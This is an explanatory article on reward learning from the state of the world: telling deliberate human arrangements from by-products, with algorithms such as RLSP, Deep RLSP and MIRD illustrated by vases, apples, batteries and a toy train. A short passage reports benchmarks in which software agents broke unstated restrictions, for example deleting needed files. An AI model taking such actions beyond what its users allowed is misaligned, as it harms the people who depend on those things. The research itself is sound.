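# Telling deliberate human arrangements from incidental or unchangeable features of the world

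## Why the state of the world is ambiguous evidence of what people want

People shape the places they live and work in, so an AI system that arrives later can use the result as evidence of what they want kept. A place's world state is everything that is true of it at one moment, including where the objects stand, which doors are locked and which files sit on a disk. A feature is any one describable aspect of that state, such as "the vase is intact". Some features exist because somebody wanted them, but others came about through accident, wear or weather, or were there before anyone had a say, so the evidence is mixed. Telling them apart is a problem in reward learning, the part of AI research on inferring people's wishes from their behaviour and its results. Psychologists and archaeologists face versions of the same problem.

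Suppose a household robot enters a room for the first time. A basket full of apples stands by the door, and an unbroken vase stands on the floor halfway across the room. Dust lies on the shelves, and a pillar in the middle holds up the ceiling. The basket and vase examples come from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019), which proposed that a robot could infer what people want from a single state of the world.

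The apples are a deliberate arrangement, a feature that people brought about or kept up because they wanted it. Dust that blew in through the window is a natural feature, which comes from processes that involve no human action. The handprint somebody left in the dust is a by-product, a feature that people caused without aiming at it, as are crumbs under the table and a worn strip of carpet. The pillar is an unalterable feature because the people who live here could not have changed it. But an architect chose the pillar, so the label depends on whose wishes are at issue. People can also change some natural features, for example by wiping away dust.

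The intact vase belongs to the fifth and last kind, things that have stayed as they were. Perhaps the household steps round it with care, or perhaps nobody has thought about it for years. Much of any room is left as it is because people like it, have not noticed it, or would find it too much trouble to change. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is a poor guide to how clean he would like the room to be. This kind is hard to interpret because an observer has to work out why people did not act, and there are usually more reasons for not acting than for acting.

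The boundaries between the kinds are also unclear. Philosophers commonly define an artifact as an object that somebody makes intentionally for a purpose, which excludes both stars and a woodcarver's shavings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* challenges this definition with the example of a path that people wear into the ground by walking between the kitchen and the vegetable garden. The path begins as a by-product, and it is unclear whether it becomes an artifact when the owner notices it and approves, or only when she starts sweeping the leaves off it. For a robot reseeding the lawn, the path's origin matters less than whether anyone now wants it, so the definition of a deliberate arrangement above includes features that people merely maintain.

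### Why an agent would look at the room at all

Instructions are an incomplete guide to what people want, because people seldom mention what to leave alone. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training agents by trial and error, the designer gives instructions through a reward function, which scores states of the world numerically to represent what someone wants. The agent learns to reach states with high scores, and anything the designer left out of the score has no influence on what it does.

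In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves and is rewarded for speed. It might track dirt and oil over clean furniture, or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry, because its designer never thought to forbid either. They argue that such preferences are easy to forget because there are so many of them and the world normally satisfies them already. They compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a formal description of an action has to specify everything that stays the same as well as what changes.

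Telling the robot to change as little as possible would protect the wine, but it would also penalize changes that people want. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a robot asked for coffee buys a cup instead of making one, because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker. The designer needs a way to separate changes people would mind from changes they would not, and the state of the room provides one. People have been acting in the room for a long time, so its present state already reflects their wishes to some extent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a row of shoes at an entrance that someone took the trouble to align neatly.

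People can learn about someone from their room. The psychologist Sam Gosling shows two dormitory rooms that were identical before the students moved in and plainly different a few weeks later. In his studies of bedrooms and offices, independent observers tended to agree with one another about the occupants, and their impressions had some accuracy. But they were judging personality, which is different from judging whether a particular stack of paper can be thrown away. Some clues are also deliberately arranged to look accidental. The announcement of a talk by Gosling at the Research Center for Group Dynamics gives high-brow books left casually on a coffee table as an example of a deliberate signal.

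### Guarding the dust and clearing away the apples

A constraint is a limit on what an agent may do or change while it pursues its task. An agent that infers constraints from the state of a room can make two opposite errors. It may clean carefully around dust because it assumes the household wants to keep it. The agent has then inferred a spurious constraint, a limit based on a feature that nobody chose or cares about. Or it may mistake a basket of apples for clutter and empty it onto the compost heap. This is a missing constraint, a limit that people do want but the agent overlooks because it mistakes a chosen feature for an accident.

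People make the second error too. In November 2025 a volunteer at the Keelung Museum of Art in Taiwan noticed a dusty mirror and wiped it with toilet paper. The mirror was part of a work by Chen Sung-chih, and NDTV reported that the volunteer had removed 40 years of dust and damaged the piece beyond repair. According to Asia Business Daily's *It Wasn't Just Dust... Volunteer Damages Art Museum Exhibit by Wiping Mirror*, the volunteer was patrolling the gallery and took the dust for dirt, which would have been a sound judgment in nearly any other building.

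Software agents often overlook unstated limits. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models and four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools, on 48 computer tasks. When the task description included the restrictions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. When the experimenters left the restrictions out, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but complied in 4.7%, and every completed run broke a restriction. It would be unfair to blame this purely on a failure to notice, because the agents may have had no other evidence of the restrictions.

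Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, come closer to the robot's situation with 205 simulated scenarios in which an agent could discover an unstated limit by exploring. For instance, a user who says "delete old documents" does not mean active projects or files that have no backup. The models often missed these limits, and the best of the 16 tested met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. That score partly reflects selection, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Newer models have since superseded the ones they tested.

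Mistaking a deliberate arrangement for an accident can do more harm than the reverse. A robot that preserves the dust on a shelf wastes effort and leaves the shelf dirty, but somebody can clean it the next day, whereas a discarded keepsake is gone for good. A cautious designer will therefore let a robot preserve many things nobody cares about to avoid losing one that somebody does. A demonstration in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) follows roughly this policy. A robot waits until a desk is unoccupied, identifies an empty juice bottle as rubbish and bins it, but leaves the laptop, the charging power bank and every item of uncertain status where they are. This is sensible for one desk, but in a house where most things are of uncertain status, the robot would hardly tidy anything. It would eventually have to estimate how likely it is that somebody chose a given feature.

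### Weighing a feature as evidence

Inferring what people want from the state of the world requires some idea of how the world works and how people choose. The rules by which one world state leads to the next, with and without human action, are called the dynamics. Dust settles on shelves and apples fall from trees without human help, but apples do not end up in a basket by the door unless someone puts them there. Shah and colleagues note that if the dynamics are unknown, it is hard to tell whether humans created a feature at all.

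For the second, researchers commonly assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability growing exponentially in the options' value. Jeon and colleagues write the model, in its simple form, as

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. Suppose that for Alice, who lives in the room, stepping round the vase is worth one unit more than walking straight through it. At β = 0 she is as likely to do one as the other. At β = 1 the odds that she steps round it are about 2.7 to 1, and at β = 3 about 20 to 1. So the model allows for mistakes, and it makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

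The robot can now compare two explanations of a feature F: that someone wanted it, and that nobody cared. Jeon and colleagues have the robot update its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that reward function, and then rescaling so that the results add up to one. If one divides the result for one explanation by the result for the other, the rescaling factor cancels. What remains is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

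P(wanted | F) / P(nobody cared | F) = [P(wanted) / P(nobody cared)] × [P(F | wanted) / P(F | nobody cared)]

The posterior odds that somebody chose the feature equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the feature is if someone wanted it than if nobody cared.

Objects in the room differ in how much evidence they provide about what the household wants, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the prior odds that the household wants apples gathered are 1 to 4. The probability of a full basket by the door is 0.5 if it does and 0.001 if nobody cares about apples. The likelihood ratio is therefore 500, and the odds rise to 125 to 1. For dust, suppose the prior odds that anyone wants it are 1 to 1,000. Dust is certain to be there if someone wants it and 95% likely if nobody cares, so the ratio is about 1.05 and the odds barely change. For an intact vase, the ratio depends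 on where it stood. In a busy room, careful people might keep it whole with probability 0.9 and careless people with probability 0.1, which gives a ratio of 9. In a corner where nobody walks, the ratio would be close to 1.

The prior odds do a lot of work here, and the setting can shift them. Correio Braziliense's *Soube dessa?* (2026) tells of a young man who took off his worn sneaker in the Guggenheim Museum in New York and set it down near the exhibits. Several visitors stopped to admire and photograph it. In a museum the prior odds that an object on the floor is there for people to look at are high. (The shoe was in fact there on purpose, though not the museum's.)

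The formula's result can mislead because it compares only two explanations and omits a third, that Bob dislikes the mess but has no time to deal with it. The Boltzmann-rational model also treats human error as noise, whereas people make systematic mistakes. According to *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences because people have false beliefs and cognitive biases. For example, someone who keeps a broken radio may believe that it works.

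### Three questions to ask of any feature

Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent must distinguish what the user "couldn't control" from what the user "deliberately designed". By-products and things left as they are fit neither description. The household, for example, could have prevented the crumbs but did not design them. In terms of the odds, sorting a feature means answering three questions.

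A household may have a basket of apples only because a previous tenant left the apples behind or a child filled the basket while playing shop. Each such possibility makes the basket more likely in a household that has no interest in apples, and so makes it weaker evidence that the household wants them.

A feature is evidence of what someone wants only if a different wish would have led to a different feature. Tenants live with a pillar they cannot move whether they love it or hate it, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the robot learns nothing about their taste in pillars. It still should not conclude that the pillar can be removed, because the odds concern only whether someone chose a feature, and people can depend heavily on things they never chose.

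Shah and Krasheninnikov use effort to work out how the world would look if nobody cared. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, so an intact vase is unlikely under most of the reward functions Alice might have. A dusty vase is likely under nearly all of them, because dust gathers without any effort from her. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, offer a house of cards as the clear case. It doesn't form by chance, and even a visitor who has never seen one knows to walk carefully. They also mention a business card with a piece of gum on it, which might be rubbish or might have sentimental value. It would look the same either way, so the robot would do best to ask.

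## An intact vase: inferring a preference by simulating the past

To treat effort as evidence, a robot must work out what the room would look like if nobody had made an effort. Shah and colleagues wrote an algorithm to do this, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the shortest route. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door will walk through the vase, even though it can predict that the vase will break. But Alice had been using the room for some time before the robot arrived, and the vase is still intact.

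The argument then proceeds by elimination. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it. If she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over on her way across. The remaining possibility is that she cared about keeping it intact. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue the same way about a clean floor, since people who were indifferent to dirt would sooner or later have walked in with dirty shoes. The weak point is the claim that an indifferent Alice would probably have broken the vase, and most of the algorithm is there to estimate that probability.

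### Adding up the pasts

On arrival the robot observes one state, s₀. It also has the dynamics, a number T of steps for which Alice has supposedly been acting, and a list of features that the researchers wrote by hand, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features,

r(s) = θ · f(s)

where f(s) lists the features of state s and θ lists the weights. A negative weight on broken vases means that Alice dislikes them. The robot's job is to estimate θ.

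For any candidate θ, the robot can predict how Alice would act. RLSP uses the Boltzmann-rational model again, but now the value of an action includes everything Alice can expect to follow from it:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect by the end of the T steps if she takes action a in state s. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all her possible actions, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Q has to include later rewards because a step towards a vase does no harm until the step after it.

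A trajectory, written τ, is a full sequence of states and actions. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability of Alice's action and the probability of what the world did in response:

p(τ | θ) = p(start) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard technique for inferring a reward function from behaviour, looks for the θ that makes the observed trajectories most probable. The robot in Alice's room has observed no trajectory, only where one ended. So it adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that could have ended there:

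p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every τ that ends in s₀

The sum includes pasts in which Alice walked around the vase every day and pasts in which she hardly moved. Pasts in which she walked through the vase contribute nothing, because they end with the vase broken.

A small invented model illustrates the size of the effect. Each time Alice crosses the room, she either walks through the vase or takes a detour and loses one unit of reward to the delay. She treats each crossing as a separate decision. If she is indifferent to the vase, she takes the detour with probability 0.27, and the vase survives five crossings with probability 0.0014. If a broken vase is worth −4 to her, those probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.78. The vase is therefore about 560 times more likely to be intact after five crossings if she cares that much than if she is indifferent. After one crossing, the ratio would be only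 3.5.

RLSP finds the best θ by gradient ascent, which means that it repeatedly nudges the weights in whichever direction makes s₀ more probable. The gradient of the logarithm of a sum is the gradient of the sum divided by the sum. Applying that to the formula above gives

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The last factor is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if the robot had watched that past. The factor before it is the probability of that past, given the room as the robot found it and the current guess at θ. RLSP thus amounts to ordinary IRL on simulated demonstrations, weighted by their probability.

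To compute the gradient for a single past, the algorithm compares two forecasts for each of Alice's actions, one from before she acts and one from after her action is fixed. Each forecast lists the feature totals expected by the end if she behaves as the current θ predicts. In the invented model, when the weight on broken vases is still zero, the forecast before a crossing is 0.73 broken vases. Once she takes the detour, the forecast drops to zero, and the difference of −0.73 pushes the weight down. When the weight has reached −4, the model already gives the detour a high probability, so the difference is only −0.05.

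The push never reaches zero in this model, so the weight would keep falling forever. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero that makes large weights less plausible in advance. If the prior has a standard deviation of one, the weight in the invented model settles near −0.6 after one crossing and near −1.7 after five.

Comparing forecasts instead of counting what happened also separates Alice's choices from her luck. The forecast after her action averages over everything the world might do next, so if a gust of wind then drops an apple into the basket, that doesn't count as something she did. Earlier work on this kind of IRL used an approximation that credits a person with whatever state followed an action, an error that averages out over many demonstrations. Shah and colleagues derived an exact version because the error can't average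 out when a robot has only a single state to learn from. However, a robot whose model of the world didn't include wind would still attribute the apple to Alice.

RLSP uses dynamic programming to sum over the possible pasts, because there are too many to list one by one. With five possible moves at each step, 20 steps allow about 95 trillion sequences of actions. The algorithm works forward one step at a time and stores, for each state, the probability of being there and the gradient accumulated on the way. This makes the sum manageable when the world is a grid with few squares and objects, but the algorithm still has to visit every possible state.

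### What counts as effort

In RLSP, a feature takes effort if few of the things Alice might have done would have produced it. This is different from physical exertion, since her reward depends on the states she passes through and has no term for how tired she gets. Hanging a coat on a hook takes two seconds, but someone who wandered about the hall picking things up and dropping them would almost never do it by chance.

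This is why effort helps identify the features that people chose. Suppose the robot samples possible Alices whose feelings about a broken vase follow the Gaussian prior, with a standard deviation of one. In the invented model, only about one Alice in six minds enough to be more likely than not to take the detour. If the vase is still intact after many crossings, the robot can rule out most of the others, while finding dust on the vase would let it rule out almost none of them.

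But effort can also produce things nobody wanted. A heap of sawdust under a workbench does not form by itself, and few courses of action lead to one. Suppose Alice made the sawdust while building a bookcase, which she then gave to her sister. If the robot's list of features includes sawdust but not the bookcase, the most likely explanation it can consider is that she likes sawdust. Her effort shows that she wanted something along the way. To identify what she wanted, the robot must have that thing among its features and be able to distinguish it from side effects.

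### Vases, apples and batteries

The inferred reward is hard to test on its own because RLSP assumes that Alice worked towards s₀. The reward it infers therefore nearly always ranks s₀ highest, and a robot following only that reward would stand still. So Shah and colleagues also gave the robot a stated reward that left out part of what Alice wanted. The robot planned using the sum of the two rewards, and the researchers measured how much of Alice's true reward it obtained, as a fraction of what a perfect plan would have obtained.

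The researchers compared RLSP with three simpler methods. The first followed only the stated reward, and the second also penalized any change from the features present when the robot arrived. The third, relative reachability, penalized actions that made states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. The researchers tuned the balance between task and caution separately for every method, so RLSP's advantage did not come from a poor setting for one of the others.

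| Robot | Vase in the way | Apple harvest | Batteries, full task stated | Batteries, only the door stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Penalty for any change | succeeds | fails | succeeds if the penalty is small | fails |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | fails | succeeds if the penalty is small | fails |
| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

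In the room with the vase, RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot went around the vase. Two other robots did the same, one because it was penalized for changing things and the other because it was penalized for changes that can't be undone. A simple rule against changing things would therefore have worked just as well in the example that motivates the paper's argument.

The apple world has three trees and a basket. The basket is empty when Alice starts and holds two apples when the robot arrives, and the stated reward is zero everywhere. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket and a negative weight on apples left on the trees, so the robot picked more apples. The robots that used penalties had no reason to pick any. This is little evidence against the penalties, which were designed to limit damage, not to discover tasks. Shah and colleagues doubt that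 robots should take up work this way, since a robot might do the inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

The most telling case involves an irreversible change that Alice wants, which is using up a battery to keep a toy train running. The train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery. There were two spare batteries when Alice began and there is one now, and the train is running. In the harder version, Alice tells the robot only to go to the door. Both penalized robots treat putting a battery in the train as a side effect to avoid, so the train stops. The RLSP robot fetches the battery, goes to the door, and leaves the door only to deliver the battery to the train.

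All of these worlds are small grids with known dynamics, and their features were chosen by people who knew what the answer should be. The researchers present them as proofs of concept. They also tested RLSP with a train that moves by itself, which it handled, and with a vase far from any route Alice would take, which the robot broke.

The robot has to assume a value for T, the length of time Alice has been acting. If T is too small, she has had time for only one or two actions, which could have served many different goals, so the robot stays unsure what she wants. If T is too large, the robot is still careful around the vase, since a vase that has survived longer is better evidence of care, but it gets worse at inferring which chores she wants done. Two apples collected in a hundred steps suggest that she barely likes apples. In the battery world, if T is 100, the only possible explanation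 is that Alice waited until the 98th step to put a battery in the train, and hardly any reward function would lead her to do that. Even with a bad T, though, the robot did about as well as it would have with the stated reward alone.

That reassurance may not hold in real houses. Shah and colleagues point out that people make long plans in several layers, and a robot that sees only part of a plan may infer bad rewards. The formula also treats s₀ as the end of Alice's plan. If the robot arrives while she is cooking and there are chopped onions on the board, RLSP can mistake the chopped onions for her goal.

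### A liking for carpets and a dislike of batteries

The tests judge the robot by what it does, so it can succeed even if some of the weights it inferred are wrong. RLSP correctly inferred that Alice dislikes broken vases, but it also inferred that she slightly likes carpets, which she doesn't. The robot knew where she had started, and the routes from there to her door usually cross a carpet. Alice therefore walked on carpet in nearly every past that fitted the evidence, and a liking for carpets makes those pasts more probable.

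So does a wish to reach the door, but the Gaussian prior probably keeps the inference from attributing everything to that wish. The prior penalizes the squares of the weights, so it favors two moderate weights over one large one. If two features always occur together and need a combined weight of 2 to explain the evidence, putting all of it on one feature gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while splitting it evenly gives 1² + 1² = 2. A feature that merely accompanies the wanted one therefore receives some of the weight.

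The researchers then withheld Alice's starting point and had the robot treat every possible start as equally likely. Many of the pasts this added avoid the carpets, so the robot no longer inferred that she liked them. The weight on carpets fell to just below zero, which was more accurate. The robot also inferred a weaker dislike of broken vases, because in some of the added pasts she never went near the vase. In the apple world, one or both apples could now have been in the basket from the beginning, so the robot inferred a weaker interest in apples. That is the right change, since a previous tenant could have left some there.

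The dislike of batteries proved more stubborn. One battery has gone and the train is running, from which RLSP concluded that Alice wants the train to run and also that she wants fewer batteries around. Shah and colleagues explain that the two preferences are nearly indistinguishable in this world. Nobody can keep the train going without using up batteries, and nobody ever supplies new ones. When they withheld the starting state, the dislike became only slightly weaker, since a few of the new pasts began with the battery already gone. (A faint new error also appeared, a positive weight close to zero on the train losing its charge.)

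Considering a wider range of possible pasts could correct the carpet error but not the battery error. Some routes across a room avoid the carpet, so including them breaks the link between carpets and doors. But no possible past in the battery world both keeps the train supplied with batteries and increases the number of batteries left. The robot would need to see Alice in another setting, such as buying batteries in a shop.

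The missing battery is a by-product. Mistaking it for a goal did no harm in the experiment because the true task also required using up batteries. In a house with a full drawer of spares and no train, the same reward weight would give a robot a reason to throw the batteries out.

A person who learned that Alice likes the train to run would no longer need to assume she hates batteries to explain why one is missing. Weakening one explanation because another accounts for the same evidence is called explaining away. RLSP has trouble with this because it returns a single best θ, which can include both preferences at half strength. Shah and colleagues also describe a sampling version that produces a distribution over θ. In that distribution, one preference would be strong where the other is weak, so the robot could recognize that it should ask. But in their trials they averaged the samples into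 one θ, which loses that information, and they didn't develop the method further because it was slower and noisier.

### What Alice asks for and what her room suggests

People give a robot instructions because they want something to change, but the inferred reward favours leaving things as they are. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a doctoral dissertation on the same idea. If Alice asks the robot to tidy a messy room, the inferred reward won't favour tidying it. The robot needs a way to let her instruction override the preferences it inferred from the room, but only where she wants a change.

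The 2019 experiments used plain addition:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ × θ_spec

where θ_spec is the stated reward and λ sets how much it counts. If λ is too low the robot never starts, and if it is too high the vase is in danger again. The researchers could tune λ because they had written down the true reward and could check the results against it. In an ordinary house nobody has that list.

They also tried a method that looks more principled. Instead of adding the stated reward at the end, they centred the prior on it and let RLSP adjust it based on s₀. They raise a good objection to this themselves, which is that the robot then expects, before looking at the room, that the wishes Alice has been acting on resemble what she has just asked for. The two will predictably differ, because she is asking for a change to a state she has already arranged to suit her. In tests in the room, train and battery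 worlds, the two methods did about equally well, with addition perhaps a little more robust.

Those tests scored what the robot achieved, so they could miss one advantage of the second method. Suppose Alice says she wants the train to run. If the robot includes this in its prior, her wish already helps explain why the battery is missing, so the robot infers a weaker dislike of batteries. With the additive method, the robot adds her instruction only after making its inference, so the inferred dislike is not reduced.

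Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest splitting the inferred reward instead. One part would describe the task Alice was doing, such as going to the black door, and the other would describe what she likes to keep as it is. The robot would add only the second part to its instructions. It could learn the split by observing several people who do different tasks but mostly agree about vases, or one person whose tasks change. This comes close to separating deliberate arrangements from by-products, since the split would attribute the missing battery to the task of running the train. But they propose it as future work and give no algorithm.

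*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), a follow-up paper, considers what to do when two sources of evidence contradict each other. In its example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The textbook procedure is to multiply the two likelihoods, which works when both models of Alice are right. When one is confidently wrong, every candidate reward has a tiny likelihood under one model or the other, and rescaling those tiny numbers gives more or less arbitrary results.

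Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two rewards produce. The algorithm picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of trajectories, 30% from an agent pursuing the first reward and 70% from an agent pursuing the second. It then runs IRL on the whole set to find a single reward function that would produce this mixture. Repeating this with other proportions gives a spread of rewards whose behaviour lies between that of the two originals. They prove that acting on any reward in the spread is, by Alice's true standard, no worse than acting on the worse of the two originals, though this is a weak guarantee if both are bad.

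MIRD also does not generally cover combinations of weights from the inferred and stated rewards, which matters for carpets and batteries. The inferred reward may be right about the vase but wrong about the batteries, while the stated reward is right about the batteries but doesn't cover the vase. The robot should then take the vase weight from the inferred reward and the battery weight from the stated one. A variant, MIRD-IF, covers these combinations by simulating agents for every way of choosing each weight from one source or the other. Ten disputed weights produce 1,024 combinations, and a robot that treats them all as plausible will often hesitate to act.

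Krasheninnikov and colleagues show that drawback in a small cooking world where flour can be irreversibly made into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. One reward strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. If each weight might be wrong independently, the true reward could value only pasta, so the robot should leave the flour alone. If the two rewards are roughly right about behaviour, Alice will have cake or toast, so the robot should make the dough. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the right action depends on what kind of mistake the robot thinks its sources make.

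In one test, the researchers did use a reward inferred by RLSP. A cake was already on the counter, so RLSP put a weight of about 0.1 on cakes, and a hand-written reward also rewarded cakes. Six of the seven methods they compared made another cake. Because the two rewards agreed, the test gives little evidence about the harder situation in which they conflict.

More evidence of the right kind can reduce the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, provided that each can resolve an ambiguity that the other cannot. The theorem covers sources that are correct but incomplete, so it does not apply when one is wrong. The paper adds that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, and that data from several environments could leave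 less. For Alice's carpets, this would mean looking at a second room with the carpets in different places.

The robot could also ask, which Shah and Krasheninnikov say would be ideal wherever the two rewards conflict. Later work treats asking as a planning problem. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) deals with subgoals that a person has but leaves unstated. The agent keeps one list of subgoals it knows the person has and another of those it knows the person does not have, and each answer moves a subgoal onto one of them. The second list would suit the battery case. After one question, the robot would know that Alice does not mind spare batteries, whereas RLSP has only a weight that is too negative. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the value of the information to decide when a household assistant should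 ask for clarification. A robot unsure about thousands of household objects would need some such rule to limit its questions.

### From a grid to a balancing cheetah

In its current form, RLSP can't be used beyond small environments like the grid, because it has to visit every state and a real room has too many. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues published Deep RLSP, which replaces the full sum over pasts with a sample of likely ones. The robot works backwards from s₀ with two learned models. An inverse policy predicts which action the person has just taken, and an inverse dynamics model predicts what state the world was in before that action. By alternating between them, the robot can simulate any number of steps into the past.

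It then simulates forwards, with a policy trained on the current guess at the reward, and compares the features along the two sets of trajectories:

change in θ ∝ features on the backward trajectories − features on the forward trajectories

If the simulated past contains more balancing on one leg than the current policy produces, the robot gives balancing more weight in the reward. It then retrains its policy on the new reward and repeats the cycle until the policy's behavior matches the simulated past.

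None of the training data came from people. The researchers recorded a simulated body moving at random and used the recordings to train both the inverse dynamics model and a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers. These numbers replace the hand-written features. The inverse policy learned from runs of the current policy. The researchers did not have to learn any dynamics for the forward simulation because they had the simulator itself.

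Lindner and colleagues ran their tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in reinforcement learning, mainly with a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". They trained a policy to run or hop forwards, then gave Deep RLSP only a single state from it. In both cases the algorithm learned to move forwards, though less well than a policy trained on the true reward. A MuJoCo state is more informative than a photograph because it includes the velocity of every joint as well as its position. For comparison, they cite an earlier method that needed 750 human judgments between pairs of video clips to teach the cheetah to run.

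The more ambitious test involved skills that are hard to write down as a reward, such as balancing on the front leg. The algorithm again received one or a few states. No true reward exists for balancing, so the researchers judged the results by watching videos. The cheetah had learned roughly how to balance, but it wobbled and its head sometimes touched the ground.

These are good results for imitation from very little evidence, but they barely test whether the method can tell chosen features from unchosen ones. The state of a cheetah in MuJoCo consists of the cheetah's own joints, and a policy with a definite aim had been moving all of them. The state contained nothing incidental, such as dust, and nothing caused by anyone else. Lindner and colleagues note that the "human" and the "robot" were the same body, so the robot could copy the inferred policy. A household robot has to work out what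 Alice wants and then do something different from what she did. The researchers leave safety constraints such as "don't break the vase" to future work.

The update rule could in principle make the distinction. Suppose that dust settles on a shelf about 60 steps into a stretch of 100, whatever anyone does. Dust is then present for 40 steps of both the backward and the forward simulation, so the difference is zero and dust gets no weight. But if the learned inverse model places the arrival of the dust too early, so that 90 steps of the simulated past are dusty, the difference is +50. The robot then concludes that Alice likes dust, and an error about physics has produced a spurious constraint. The same could happen with anything that was rare in the random training data. Random actions will not build a house of cards, for example, so the inverse model would have little basis for predicting what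 comes before one.

A modest change would make the test fairer. The researchers could put the cheetah in a tailwind that supplies part of its speed, or add a lamp that switches itself on and off, and check whether the inferred reward leaves out the wind and the lamp. The small grids of 2019 came closer to such a test than the physics simulator did, because they contained objects that Alice had not moved.

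### Pieces of the problem since 2021

Recent work has mostly taken up single parts of this calculation. In 2019, known dynamics seemed the hardest requirement to meet, because someone had to write down how everything in the room behaves. Language models can now supply rough dynamics for ordinary households. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* prompts a language model with a scene and a robot's plan, and the model predicts the final state as a structured list of what the robot would have cooked or combined and where each object would end up. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter go further and use a language model as the whole test environment, given a short written description of the environment's contents and rules. Both systems predict results from actions. RLSP needs to work back from results to actions, but a good forward model is enough to check whether a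 proposed past would have led to the room as found.

Physical traces can also narrow down the possible pasts. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) reconstructs what people did in a scene a short while ago from the heat they left behind and from marks that show up in ultraviolet. Combining these with ordinary images worked much better than using any one type of image alone, and the approach carried over to people and materials not in the training data. It does not try to explain why the events happened. It would still be useful for RLSP, because a warm handprint beside the vase removes from the sum every past in which nobody had been near it.

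The assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational has also been challenged. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses no fixed model of how people choose. It trains a network on examples of human behaviour with known rewards, so that the network learns to predict the reward of a state from the behaviour it observes. The network can then learn people's habitual mistakes as well. But it needs recordings of people acting, which a robot on its first day in a house does not have. One could try training such a network on finished rooms whose owners had said which things they cared about. Collecting those labels would be slow, but they would bear directly on the question that the cheetah example left open.

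*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the person already knows how to get what they want. It too works from observed actions, but it models someone who improves with practice, so their early behaviour is a poor guide to their preferences. The same problem arises when a robot infers preferences from the state of a room. If Alice moved in last week, she may have put the plates in an awkward cupboard because it was the first one she opened. A robot that simulated the past as if she were already practised at arranging her kitchen would keep putting them there.

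## A toy train, a distant vase and breathable air: what the person did not control

RLSP explains the state of a room by what Alice did there, but a robot also finds features that had little or nothing to do with her. Shah and colleagues built two small worlds around such features. One adds a toy train to the room with the vase. The train circles a fixed track by itself and breaks if anyone steps on it. Alice again asks only for the purple door.

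### Breaking a train to keep it still

The robot's list of features has one entry for each place the train can be, so the robot could conclude that Alice likes the train at the north corner. Shah and colleagues found that RLSP put no weight on any of these positions, though it inferred that she dislikes broken trains and broken vases. The robot reached the door without damaging either.

The Boltzmann-rational model explains this result. Suppose that Alice does like having the train at the north corner. The train gets there at the same moments whatever she does, so this liking adds the same amount, c, to the value of every action open to her. Her probability of choosing an action was exp(Q − V). Q rises by c for every action, so V rises by c as well, and the probability stays the same:

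exp((Q + c) − (V + c)) = exp(Q − V)

An Alice who loves the north corner therefore behaves exactly like one who has never thought about it. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the Gaussian prior keeps the weight at zero. (In this world the cancellation is not quite exact, because Alice could have stopped the train by treading on it.)

The robot with a penalty for any change broke the train immediately. Its penalty is proportional to the distance between the current features and those it found on arrival. While the train runs, two features usually differ from their starting values, because the train's old place is empty and its new place is occupied. If the train breaks in its old place, it stays there, and only the feature for broken trains differs, so breaking it early probably reduced the total penalty. The robot was obeying a spurious constraint, since nobody had chosen the train's position,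 and it destroyed a toy that Alice wanted to keep.

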